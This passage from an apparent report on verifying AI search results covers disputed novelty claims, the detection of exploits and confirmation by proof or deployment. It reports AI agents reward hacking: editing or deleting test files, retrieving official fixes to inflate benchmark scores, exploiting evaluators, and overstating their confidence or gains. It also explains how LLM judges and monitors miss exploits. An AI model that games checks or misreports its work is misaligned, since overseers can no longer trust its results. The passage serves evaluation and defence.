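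Six of these nine losses were under 70 points on AtCoder's rating scale, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. The samples are too small to rank the systems, because with six to nine problems each, one more failure would change a system's failure rate by 11 to 17 percentage points. The tuning and replay experiments have similar limits, and all the runs were short compared with the searches behind the best-known mathematical records.

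### Kinds of novelty

A result can match earlier work because the search reached it independently or because the model reproduced it from its training data. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the literature and from the model's behaviour.

| What happened | Relation to earlier work | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | The search reached a published result through its own trials | The model can't give the result when asked directly, and the log shows a gradual approach |
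| Retrieval | The model recalled a published result from its training data | The model gives the result in its first few answers, before any feedback |
| Recombination | The parts are known, but nobody has published this combination | Each part has an identifiable source, and the whole does not |
| New result | No earlier work contains or implies it | A thorough search of the literature finds nothing |

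Asking the model directly can fail to reveal retrieval, because feedback during the search may lead the model to a method it didn't mention when asked. Running the search with a model trained before the result appeared would give stronger evidence, if such a model is available and capable enough.

Novikov and colleagues write in one place that AlphaEvolve "rediscovered" the best known constructions on most of their problems, and in another that it matched them. Matching a known record's score doesn't show that the construction is the same, because two packings can have the same total radius but different arrangements.

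### The 48-multiplication method

AlphaEvolve's most publicised mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

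Each multiplication in such a scheme has the form

(a weighted sum of entries of A) × (a weighted sum of entries of B)

and every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. The scheme must not rely on xy = yx, because that rule fails when the entries are themselves matrices. A scheme that meets this condition can be applied to ever smaller blocks, which makes each multiplication saved more valuable on large matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each of five levels reduces the total by 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10%.

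Novikov and colleagues claimed the first scheme of this kind with 48 multiplications for complex-valued matrices. They said that getting below 49 in any number system of characteristic 0, such as the rational, real or complex numbers, had been an open problem for 56 years. These conditions matter because, as they acknowledged, methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but could not be applied recursively, and 47 were enough in arithmetic with only two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0.

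| Date | Coefficients of the scheme | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 1969, Strassen | Any field | 49 |
| 2022, Fawzi and colleagues | The two-element field | 47 |
| November 2024, Kaporin | Complex, found numerically | 48 |
| May 2025, AlphaEvolve | Complex, exact | 48 |
| June 2025, Dumas and colleagues | Rational, exact | 48 |

The third row casts doubt on the claim to be first. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result. He looked for numerical solutions of the Brent equations, which the weights must satisfy for the scheme to be correct. This problem has 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* cites a 2024 document in which Kaporin verified his scheme "exact up to the floating point tolerance". Errors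 as small as rounding error are strong evidence of a solution but not a proof, because some systems of equations have very good approximate solutions with no exact one nearby. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded every weight to a whole or half number and tested the result exactly. The claim to be first is therefore defensible for an exact scheme, but Kaporin has a good case for having reached 48 multiplications six months earlier.

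The two schemes are also different. Replacing A with AV and B with V⁻¹B, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the product AB unchanged. Similar changes, undone at the end, are possible on the outer sides of A and B. Each scheme therefore belongs to a family of schemes with the same number of multiplications but different weights. Dumas and colleagues found a scheme in AlphaEvolve's family that uses only rational weights. A follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), cites a proof that Kaporin's scheme can't be rewritten without complex numbers, so the two schemes can't belong to the same family.

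The rational version also answered an early objection. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, noted that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so AlphaEvolve's scheme could need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers. With rational weights, it needs 48. The scheme now works in any number system that allows division by 2, a wider range than AlphaEvolve's developers had claimed.

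Davis's doubts about its practical value have held up better. Multiplications are only part of the work, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the other operations to 204. Two rounds of Shmuel Winograd's later version of Strassen's method take 49 multiplications and the equivalent of 165 additions. When the entries are m by m blocks, the new scheme saves one block multiplication, or about 2m³ operations, but adds 39 block additions, or 39m² operations. It therefore uses fewer operations once m exceeds about 20, but one round can't save more than about 2%. The time spent moving data in memory could easily cancel that gain. The follow-up by Dumas and colleagues improves the scheme's accuracy, which is often a weakness of fast methods.

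AlphaEvolve's method for finding the scheme mostly recombined familiar techniques, though such a search can still produce a new mathematical object. AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based optimiser and made 15 successive changes to reach the final program, including adding random noise and a penalty that pushed weights toward whole and half numbers. *Symmetries of matrix multiplication algorithms. I* (2015) had already described numerical optimisation as a usual way to solve the Brent equations.

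### "Open" problems with published answers

AI developers often test their systems on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists in an online index. On 31 October 2025, the index listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. But solutions are scattered across many papers, and the index can miss some. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that two mathematicians used GPT-5 to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems not marked as solved.

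A system that proves a result already in the literature can easily appear to have solved an open problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems. The register has 24 entries in which an AI system produced a result with little human help and people found comparable literature only afterwards, and another 57 of this kind for which nobody has found comparable literature. Earlier work therefore turned up for about 30% of the results that at first had no known precedent, and the share could rise as people keep looking. The entries vary in importance, so this isn't a failure rate for complete solutions.

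Prior work can also be hard to recognise. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports on AI attempts at mathematical problems about Banach spaces. Its first count lists 126 full solutions, 140 cases in which the literature already contained the answer and 116 in which the literature implied it. Keyword searches can miss cases in the last group, because a more general theorem may settle a problem without mentioning it.

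### Searching for prior work and stating a record

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to claim a new result:

1. Write down the exact result, with every assumption, before looking for earlier work.
2. Look up the best known value in tables and recent surveys, and search for the number itself as well as the name of the problem.
3. Search again with weaker and stronger assumptions. For the matrix method, that means other number systems and approximate solutions.
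4. Look for more general theorems, and for the same problem under other names in neighbouring fields.
5. Follow citations backward from the last known record and forward to the newest papers that cite it.
6. Ask a language model to search too, and read every source it returns.
7. Ask the model for the result directly, without the evaluator, to see whether it could have come from training data.
8. Show the result to a specialist or a public forum before announcing it.

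No search can prove that earlier work doesn't exist, so a claim that a result is new should include a date. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) does this well, describing the problem as solved autonomously by AI "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". It adds that a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to such problems found none for this one. It also discusses autonomy separately, because some people had mistakenly thought that the proof relied on a human's observation.

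A claim to a record should also state its scope. For AlphaEvolve's matrix method, a careful announcement in May 2025 would have claimed an exact, recursively applicable scheme with complex weights and 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. It would also have mentioned the 47-multiplication scheme for the two-element field and Kaporin's numerical result. For a faster program, the scope would include the hardware, software versions, range of inputs and best competing program tested.

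## Inspecting code and search logs

A candidate's code shows how it got its score. Anyone who reads the code of the scheduler that runs only one transaction in a hundred can see what is wrong with it, even though its score looked like a record. The search log shows what the model changed at each step, which files it opened, and which candidates the evaluator rejected.

### Four ways to inspect a candidate

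| Method | What it examines | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Code, without running it | Forbidden operations and missing parts | Anything its rules don't describe |
| File and execution logs | Commands, file changes, network requests, running times | Access to answers or scoring code | Shortcuts inside the program itself |
| Language-model judge | Code, logs or both | Code that doesn't do the stated task | Flaws that depend on hardware or data |
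| Expert review | Whatever the expert asks to see | Borderline and unfamiliar cases | Rare exploits among thousands of candidates |

The static scan in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) converts a kernel's source code into a tree that represents its structure. It rejects the candidate if the tree contains no custom kernel, or if existing libraries do all the computation. Such a scan takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same code, but it may not recognise a forbidden trick written in a different way.

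Language-model judges can catch patterns that are hard to write as rules. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checks automatically for timer tampering and also has a language model read every submission before it runs.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a system that combines expert-written rules, speed limits based on physics, and a model judge in live kernel competitions. When the judge flags an exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a new rule, which takes less compute to apply and is easier to audit.

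KernelGuard is a released package that scans submissions for exploits. Over 32 days and three competitions, exploits made up 3.45% of 141,800 submissions before it was in place and 0.37% of 40,998 afterwards. Changes in who entered or what they tried could explain part of the fall, and neither figure includes exploits that nobody recognised. KernelGuard can also scan stored submissions, so users can apply a new rule to old candidates.

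### How EvilGenie's detectors compared with human review

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems. It made cheating easy by letting the AI agents read and edit the test cases and the script that ran them.

- **Held-out tests** used up to ten hidden cases per problem. They flagged a program that passed all the visible cases but failed a hidden one.
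- **A file check** flagged any change to the test files.
- **A language-model judge** read the problem and the final program, and classified the program as cheating, a heuristic or an honest attempt. A heuristic might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones.

People then reviewed the flagged programs. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for example because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. On the other 145, GPT-5 as the judge produced one false positive and missed no known cheating by the two agents compared, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. There were only four confirmed cases of cheating on these problems, which is weak support for Gabor and colleagues' claim that the judges are highly effective. A judge that catches 60% of cheating would catch all four about 13% of the time. The reviewers also only spot-checked unflagged programs, so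 they could have overlooked cheating that every detector missed. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 produced two false positives and missed two cases of cheating.

The held-out tests flagged 14 programs from three agents. Seven were cheating, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics passed every test, visible and hidden, because the benchmark's cases were not varied enough. The file check caught Google's Gemini agent deleting the test files five times after its program had passed and editing the test script once, but none of this raised its score.

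Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to the judge, whereas in Gallego's experiments 30% of winning kernels lost their gains in a hidden setting. The two studies tested for different failures. EvilGenie's hidden cases came from the same collection as the visible ones, and a reader can easily spot a program with answers written into it. Gallego changed the conditions and measured speed, which can't be determined by reading the code. The kernel that ran out of registers, for example, had no suspicious line in it.

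EvilGenie also counts cheating by programs that fail the visible tests, though a search would discard those programs anyway. On the unambiguous problems, only two programs with hard-coded answers passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests caught both. Held-out tests therefore did better at checking winning programs than the study's conclusion suggests.

### Tracing a sudden gain at Poolside

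Poolside trains coding models by reinforcement learning, which raises a score automatically, much as a search loop does. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

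A large gain was not impossible in itself. According to OpenAI, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks in eight months. What made Poolside's engineers suspicious was the suddenness of the jump and the lack of a similar gain on other benchmarks. They turned to the logs:

1. The model had searched the project's stored version history, which still contained changes made after the start of the task, including the official fix. The engineers removed the later history.
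2. More logs showed agents looking for the same projects and fixes on GitHub. Blocking the site helped, but other parts of the evaluation needed it to install software.
3. Agents then tried web archives and package registries, though not always successfully.
4. The engineers added an instruction not to copy existing solutions. Early tests showed less cheating, but it did not stop.

Some cases were hard to classify. One agent found a small published graphics program that resembled its task and used it for inspiration, as a human programmer might. Poolside is building judges for the kinds of cheating it knows about. It also keeps reviewing samples of logs, by hand and with AI agents, because those judges may miss new kinds.

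Adams and colleagues give no corrected score, so their account doesn't show how much of the jump was false. The coding company Cursor measured this for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the same benchmark. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that an AI auditor read 731 logs without knowing which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix. Yet when Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%.

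The model had retrieved the fix in about 400 of its 637 successes, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks when it could no longer do so. It could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer. A rerun under repaired conditions is therefore needed to measure how much of the score depended on the shortcut, since the logs show only how the model reached its answers.

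Logs can also show that an evaluator is too strict. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined an airline customer service benchmark, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Reading a sample of rejected candidates in a program search could similarly show that the evaluator is blocking a legitimate technique.

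### What the model says about its own steps

Search logs often include the model's confidence in a proposal and its reasons for making it. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested both in Contexto, a game in which players look for a hidden word. The game ranks every guess by its similarity in meaning to the hidden word, which has rank 1, so the researchers could check each report against an exact result.

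One experiment used language models to run an evolutionary search. For each word it proposed, the model output a probability that the word would rank in the top 100.

| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The models overstated their chances by factors of 4.8 to 9.3, but the proposals they were more confident in still tended to rank better. Gemma was the best at telling good proposals from bad ones, although its probabilities were the furthest from the truth overall. Stated confidence might therefore help a user decide which candidates to examine first, but it isn't evidence that any of them work.

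The models' explanations had no detectable effect on the words proposed later or on those words' ranks. Pan and colleagues tested this by replaying 754 steps with the parent's explanation replaced by an unrelated one, by filler text or by nothing. Any benefit of the real explanation was at most about 250 places, in a game where ranks went as high as 79,552. Each model also wrote its explanation after choosing its words, so the explanation could not have produced them.

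The experiment used small models playing a word game, and it doesn't cover reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It is still a good reason to give more weight to the commands, edits and test results in a log than to the model's commentary. At Poolside, the decisive evidence was that the model had opened the official fix.

### Why half the flags can be false

Suppose 1,000 searches each produce a winner, and 50 of the winners are exploits. A detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate programs.

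| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest programs | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

About half of the flags are false, even though the detector is right about 95% of the programs. There are 19 times as many honest programs as exploits, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as the exploits do. If p is the share of exploits, t the share of exploits caught and f the share of honest programs flagged, then

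share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A false-positive rate of 5% is realistic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its judges' thresholds to produce that rate on validation data. Gabor and colleagues also cite a detector from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of exploits. METR found exploits in 18 of 789 runs. With those error rates, the detector would raise about 15 correct flags and 35 false ones across the 789 runs.

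A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely. Reviewing 93 programs is much less work than reviewing 1,000, and the risk falls from 5% across all programs to about 0.6% among the unflagged ones. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) goes further by treating any violation found by its static checks or its AI auditor as a failure. This is reasonable when the log records a definite fact, such as a forbidden network request, but riskier when the violation is a matter of judgement.

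Requiring two judges to agree can remove most false flags. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, both will flag about 40 exploits and only two or three honest programs. However, this rule misses about ten exploits, compared with five for a single judge.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 453 winning kernels that had already passed their hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they agreed on only six. The researchers confirmed four of the six as exploits and judged the other two, including the kernel written for 64 channels, to be legitimate specialisation. If those four were the only real problems, 90% of GPT-5.5's flags were false positives.

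But the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra, and passed because their errors were within the numerical tolerance. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged differed from the reference in unusual cases, such as how they handled invalid numbers. Someone who needs mathematically correct kernels would want to know about the first group and perhaps some of the second. Requiring both models to agree discarded all these flags, so the rule is better for counting clear exploits than for deciding whether to install a kernel.

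Expert review should include some unflagged programs, because reviewing only flagged programs can't reveal what the detector missed. Even if an expert reads 100 of the 907 unflagged programs and finds no exploits, the true rate could still be about 3%, or about 27 exploits among the 907.

### Why winners contain more exploits

A detector tested on ordinary candidates may face a very different mix of programs among the winners. Suppose 1% of candidates are exploits, honest scores are normally distributed, and exploit scores are too, with the same spread but an average two standard deviations higher. Exploits then make up 18% of the candidates that score more than two standard deviations above the honest average, and 54% of those that score more than three above it.

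The search loop strengthens this effect because a successful exploit becomes a parent for later candidates. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that after an agent exploited the evaluator in one attempt, its later attempts tended to do so too. In the scheduling study, 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the one-transaction exploit, the same 5% as in the example above.

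Exploit rates measured over all attempts are easy to misread. GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software, uses a judge called HackDetector. It gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a rubric, then takes a majority vote over several verdicts. On average, it flagged 30% of attempts, including 18% that had passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were flagged and met GSO's full standard, which requires at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

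The share of all attempts that are successful exploits has to fall as the standard gets stricter, because fewer attempts of any kind meet it. The fall alone is therefore not enough to support the GSO developers' view that most exploits are too crude to meet a strict standard. If a model succeeds in 25% of its attempts, and 3% of all its attempts are successful exploits, then 12% of its successes are exploits. Correcting for exploits moved OpenAI's o3 from second to sixth place. The developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged solutions by hand, which helps to reduce false positives but doesn't measure how many exploits it missed.

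### What inspection can miss

Some flaws appear only when a program runs. The faulty kernel that Wafer investigated requested more memory than the chip provides, which a reader could spot in the code only by knowing the chip's limit. Wafer's staff became suspicious only because the measured running time was implausibly short.

A judge that works from a list of known exploits may also overlook a new one. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives its judge an extra label for exploits that fit no known category. To test whether such a label works, a user could leave one known type of exploit off the list and see whether the judge still finds it.

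Different judges can make the same mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 runs. The judges had agreed on 23 of these, but people reached the same verdict on only 18 of the 23. The 31 runs were chosen mainly because they were difficult, so these figures don't give a general error rate.

A judge may make the same mistakes as the proposer too, especially if both are the same model. If the model wrongly treats two formulas as equivalent, it may write the faulty program and then approve it. A model doesn't always approve its own work: in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged three kernels it had written, although two of them were legitimate. Using a judge from another model family is still a sensible precaution.

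Like any other check, a detector used in selection becomes part of what the search optimises. The exploits that survive are the ones it misses, so a 90% catch rate measured on ordinary exploits no longer applies. Pan and colleagues say the same of a model's stated confidence. If the search rewarded stated confidence, it would optimise the model's reports, which would then lose their value as evidence. They suggest checking reports on separate proposals that never affect selection, though they have not tested this.

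The same thing can happen after the search has finished. In the scheduling run, the top 69 programs shared one exploit. Suppose a user works down that list until a judge accepts a program. If the judge has a 10% chance of missing the exploit in each program, independently each time, there is a 99.9% chance that it will accept one of the 69. After the first confirmed exploit, repairing the evaluator is safer than moving on to the next program.

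## Confirmation by proof, deployment and experiment

Outside confirmation uses evidence that doesn't come from the search's evaluator. It helps because a program can look sound to every reader and still fail on an untested input, and a simulator can't fully predict what will happen in a data centre or a furnace. It usually takes more resources than any earlier check, so people apply it to the last few candidates.

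### A slow verifier behind a fast one

The easiest results to confirm are finite objects with a property that a computer can check. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes an example from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The MAX-4-CUT problem is to divide the nodes of a network into four sets so that as many links as possible run between different sets. Computer scientists don't expect any fast method to find the best division every time, so they study how close to the best a fast method can be guaranteed to get. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best possible result is intractable. AlphaEvolve helped to lower that limit to 98.7%.

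It did so by finding a better "gadget", a small network that translates pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. The new gadget has 19 nodes, and some of its links weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide 19 nodes among four sets, so checking a gadget by brute force is slow. AlphaEvolve therefore also made the verifier 10,000 times faster, partly by having it skip groups of cases that can't affect the answer.

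If a verifier like this skips a case that matters, a bad gadget can pass. Nagda and colleagues therefore rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, which is practical for a small number of gadgets. This second check can't recover good gadgets that the fast verifier wrongly rejected. Such an error might mean the published theorem is weaker than it could have been, but it wouldn't make the theorem false.

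The theorem also depends on an older argument, proved by people, that turns any valid gadget into a statement about networks of every size. The search did not change that argument.

### From a pattern to a proof

Checking finitely many cases cannot prove a claim about infinitely many. Such claims arise in the finite-field Kakeya problem, which replaces ordinary numbers with arithmetic modulo a prime p, so three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible.

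Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that build such a set for any prime, and scored each program on many large primes. They then gave promising constructions to Deep Think, a Google system that reasons in ordinary mathematical language, and asked it to derive and prove a formula for the size of the set. In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

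One of the three-dimensional constructions shows that, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, a Kakeya set needs at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and listing the points of AlphaEvolve's set also gives 53. Georgiev and colleagues compared Deep Think's formulas with actual sizes at several primes. A match is good evidence because Deep Think derived the formula and did not fit it to the counts. It can't rule out a mistake that affects only larger primes.

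The Lean step worked only for a fairly elementary proof whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, and AlphaProof couldn't handle it. There was also no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Results in the same paper can therefore have quite different support.

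| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checked construction | This particular object has the property | The checking program, or any claim about other sizes |
| Informal proof | The general statement, as far as expert readers can tell | A gap that the readers overlooked |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement may not say what its authors meant |

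Checking by hand can also improve a result. A related problem concerns Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point of the space, all the other points of some line through it. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces. According to Tao's follow-up paper, *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025), Deep Think generalised it and claimed a set that leaves out about 2q² log q of the q³ points. The mathematicians then simplified the surfaces by hand and raised the number left out to about 2.44q² log q. The paper gives a human-written proof.

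### What a proof assistant certifies

Proof assistant software such as Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one.

*Numina Fuse* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. It describes a system in which people and AI agents write Lean proofs together, and a project that used the system to formalise the Kakeya theorem for ordinary three-dimensional space. The theorem says that a compact set containing a segment of length 1 in every direction must be fully three-dimensional, in a precise technical sense. The proof has about 650,000 lines, of which the project added about 592,000 in the last 12 days. Lean checks each step, so nobody has to read every line. A script also confirms that the main theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out any extra axioms added to make the proof easier.

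One intermediate statement began with a condition that nothing can satisfy. It required the convex hull of a family of tubes (the smallest convex shape that contains them) to exactly equal a flat box called a plank. An AI agent gave a valid proof of the statement, because anything is true of objects that don't exist. The same reasoning proves that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square. The team corrected the condition, proved the statement again and certified that its conditions can be met.

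Within a large proof, this kind of mistake is fairly harmless. A later step could use the faulty statement only by proving that its impossible condition holds, so the work would stall. No later step would expose the mistake in the final theorem, so a person needs to read that theorem closely, along with every definition it relies on. It also helps to prove that at least one known object satisfies the conditions, and to derive a simple consequence already known to be true.

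*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) cites OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results and accompanied by Lean formalisations. If each family has one main theorem, somebody would still have to compare 372 formal statements with the claims in the manuscripts.

### AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google

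A proof can't show that a scheduling rule saves money, because the savings depend on the jobs people submit. To find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator on past snapshots of the data centres, then tested the chosen rule on recent data that the search had not seen. After it beat the existing rule, Google installed it throughout its data centres, and measurements in use agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded, for example because a machine has run out of memory while its processors are partly idle.

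The rule itself is short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If a job would take 10% of the processing capacity and 10% of the memory on one machine, that machine's priority is −2.2. If it would take 10% and 40% on another, that machine's priority is −4.75, so the job goes to the first. The last two terms penalise lopsided use, which strands resources. The rule can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that the existing software has found capable of running the job.

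Google published the formula, so outsiders can study it and try it on other records of computing jobs. They can't reproduce the 0.7% figure without Google's data, and a poor result elsewhere wouldn't refute that figure, because the search tailored the formula to Google's workloads.

A second deployed rule decides how to split up large matrix multiplications when Google trains its Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues collected input shapes from real users, used half in the search and kept the other half for testing. They report an average kernel speed-up of 23% and a 1% reduction in total training time. The two figures are consistent if the affected kernels take up about 5% of training time, which is plausible, but only Google can check this.

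AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, 32% faster. The code was tested on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The speed-up, however, applies to one model configuration on one type of hardware.

The mathematical results are much easier for outsiders to confirm. Google put the constructions in a public notebook, and anyone can recompute their properties.

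### What a controlled rollout adds

Novikov and colleagues don't describe a comparison group of data centres that kept the old scheduling rule. If all the data centres switch at once, a shift in the mix of jobs or a hardware upgrade can look like a gain from the new rule. Agreement with the simulator makes this less likely, but a comparison group would test it directly.

In a controlled rollout, the operator chooses at random which parts of the system get the new version. For a scheduler, the parts should be whole clusters of machines, because two rules working in the same cluster would compete for the same space. A sensible order is:

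1. Run the new rule beside the old one without acting on its decisions, and look for errors.
2. Choose the main measure, the acceptable limits on side effects and the length of the trial.
3. Switch a random set of clusters to the new rule, with a quick way to switch back.
4. If the gain holds up, extend the rule, but leave a few clusters on the old one to show whether the gain lasts.

Detecting a small gain can take a large trial. Suppose the share of stranded resources varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.7 points at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 130 clusters on each rule. If comparing each cluster with its own past reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 points, about ten clusters on each rule are enough.

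The operator should also measure side effects that could harm some users even as the rule improves the main figure. Tighter packing might make jobs wait longer, slow them down when jobs on the same machine compete for memory, or leave too little spare capacity for recovery when a machine fails. Such harm may not show up in averages, so the operator should also look at the slowest 1% of jobs and at each group of users. Even a trial of a few weeks gives little evidence of how the rule will perform during a rare failure or a seasonal peak.

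### The A-Lab dispute

A further difficulty with laboratory results is that somebody has to interpret the measurements. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) introduced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that plans recipes, heats mixed powders and analyses the products. The paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets that computer calculations had predicted to be stable.

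The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, and software compares the pattern with the one expected for the target. In 2024, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues challenged the identifications and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. One of their concerns was disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real sample two similar elements may share positions at random. The disordered material may already be known, and its diffraction pattern can be hard to distinguish from the predicted material's.

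Szymanski and colleagues replied formally in their *Author Correction* (2026), writing that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" in the article's title to "inorganic materials". They also rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion in 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which probably explains why they counted 40 successes, not 41. If that compound is removed from both totals and only confirmed successes count, the success rate falls from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

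The critics were therefore right about novelty as most readers had understood it. The claim that a robotic laboratory can make a good share of its targets has held up better. Peer reviewers assessed the new analysis, but it came from the original team and used the original patterns, so it is not an independent replication. A stronger test would be to send a second laboratory coded samples, with known compounds and failed products among them, and ask it to identify them using an additional technique. That laboratory could also make the compounds itself to test the recipes.

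### Testing research methods against human work

To test an AI-proposed method for training other AI systems, researchers train a model with it and measure the gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that matched the gain from a recent human-written paper their models had never seen. That paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

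The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The fixed comparison matters because an agent can describe a small gain as a breakthrough, and the article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". But this version of the test involves only one human method, which is a published success, and nobody knows how many human attempts at the same problem failed.

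Some research questions have no single number by which to compare results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. With six days and thousands of dollars of computing, the agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. These graders know the difficulties better than an ordinary reviewer, though they may prefer their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

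### Cost, delay and the number of candidates

| Confirmation | What it covered | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force check of gadgets | The final gadgets | 10,000 times the fast verifier's running time |
| Lean proof of the Kakeya theorem | One theorem | More than four months |
| Use in Google's data centres | One scheduling rule | Continuing measurement, with real jobs at risk |
| A-Lab synthesis | 58 target materials | 17 days |
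| Research by agents, graded by the papers' authors | Two research questions | Six days and thousands of dollars of computing for the agents' research, plus the authors' time for grading |

A second measure that is easy to run can reduce the number of candidates before confirmation. With any confirmation method, the few candidates tested are usually the ones the search ranked highest, so their success rate doesn't apply to the rest.

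Suppose a search proposes 10,000 molecules that should bind to a protein. A laboratory tests the 20 with the highest scores, and 8 appear to bind. The developers could report a hit rate of 40%. Now suppose the laboratory also tests three control groups of 20 molecules in the same batch, without knowing which group each molecule belongs to.

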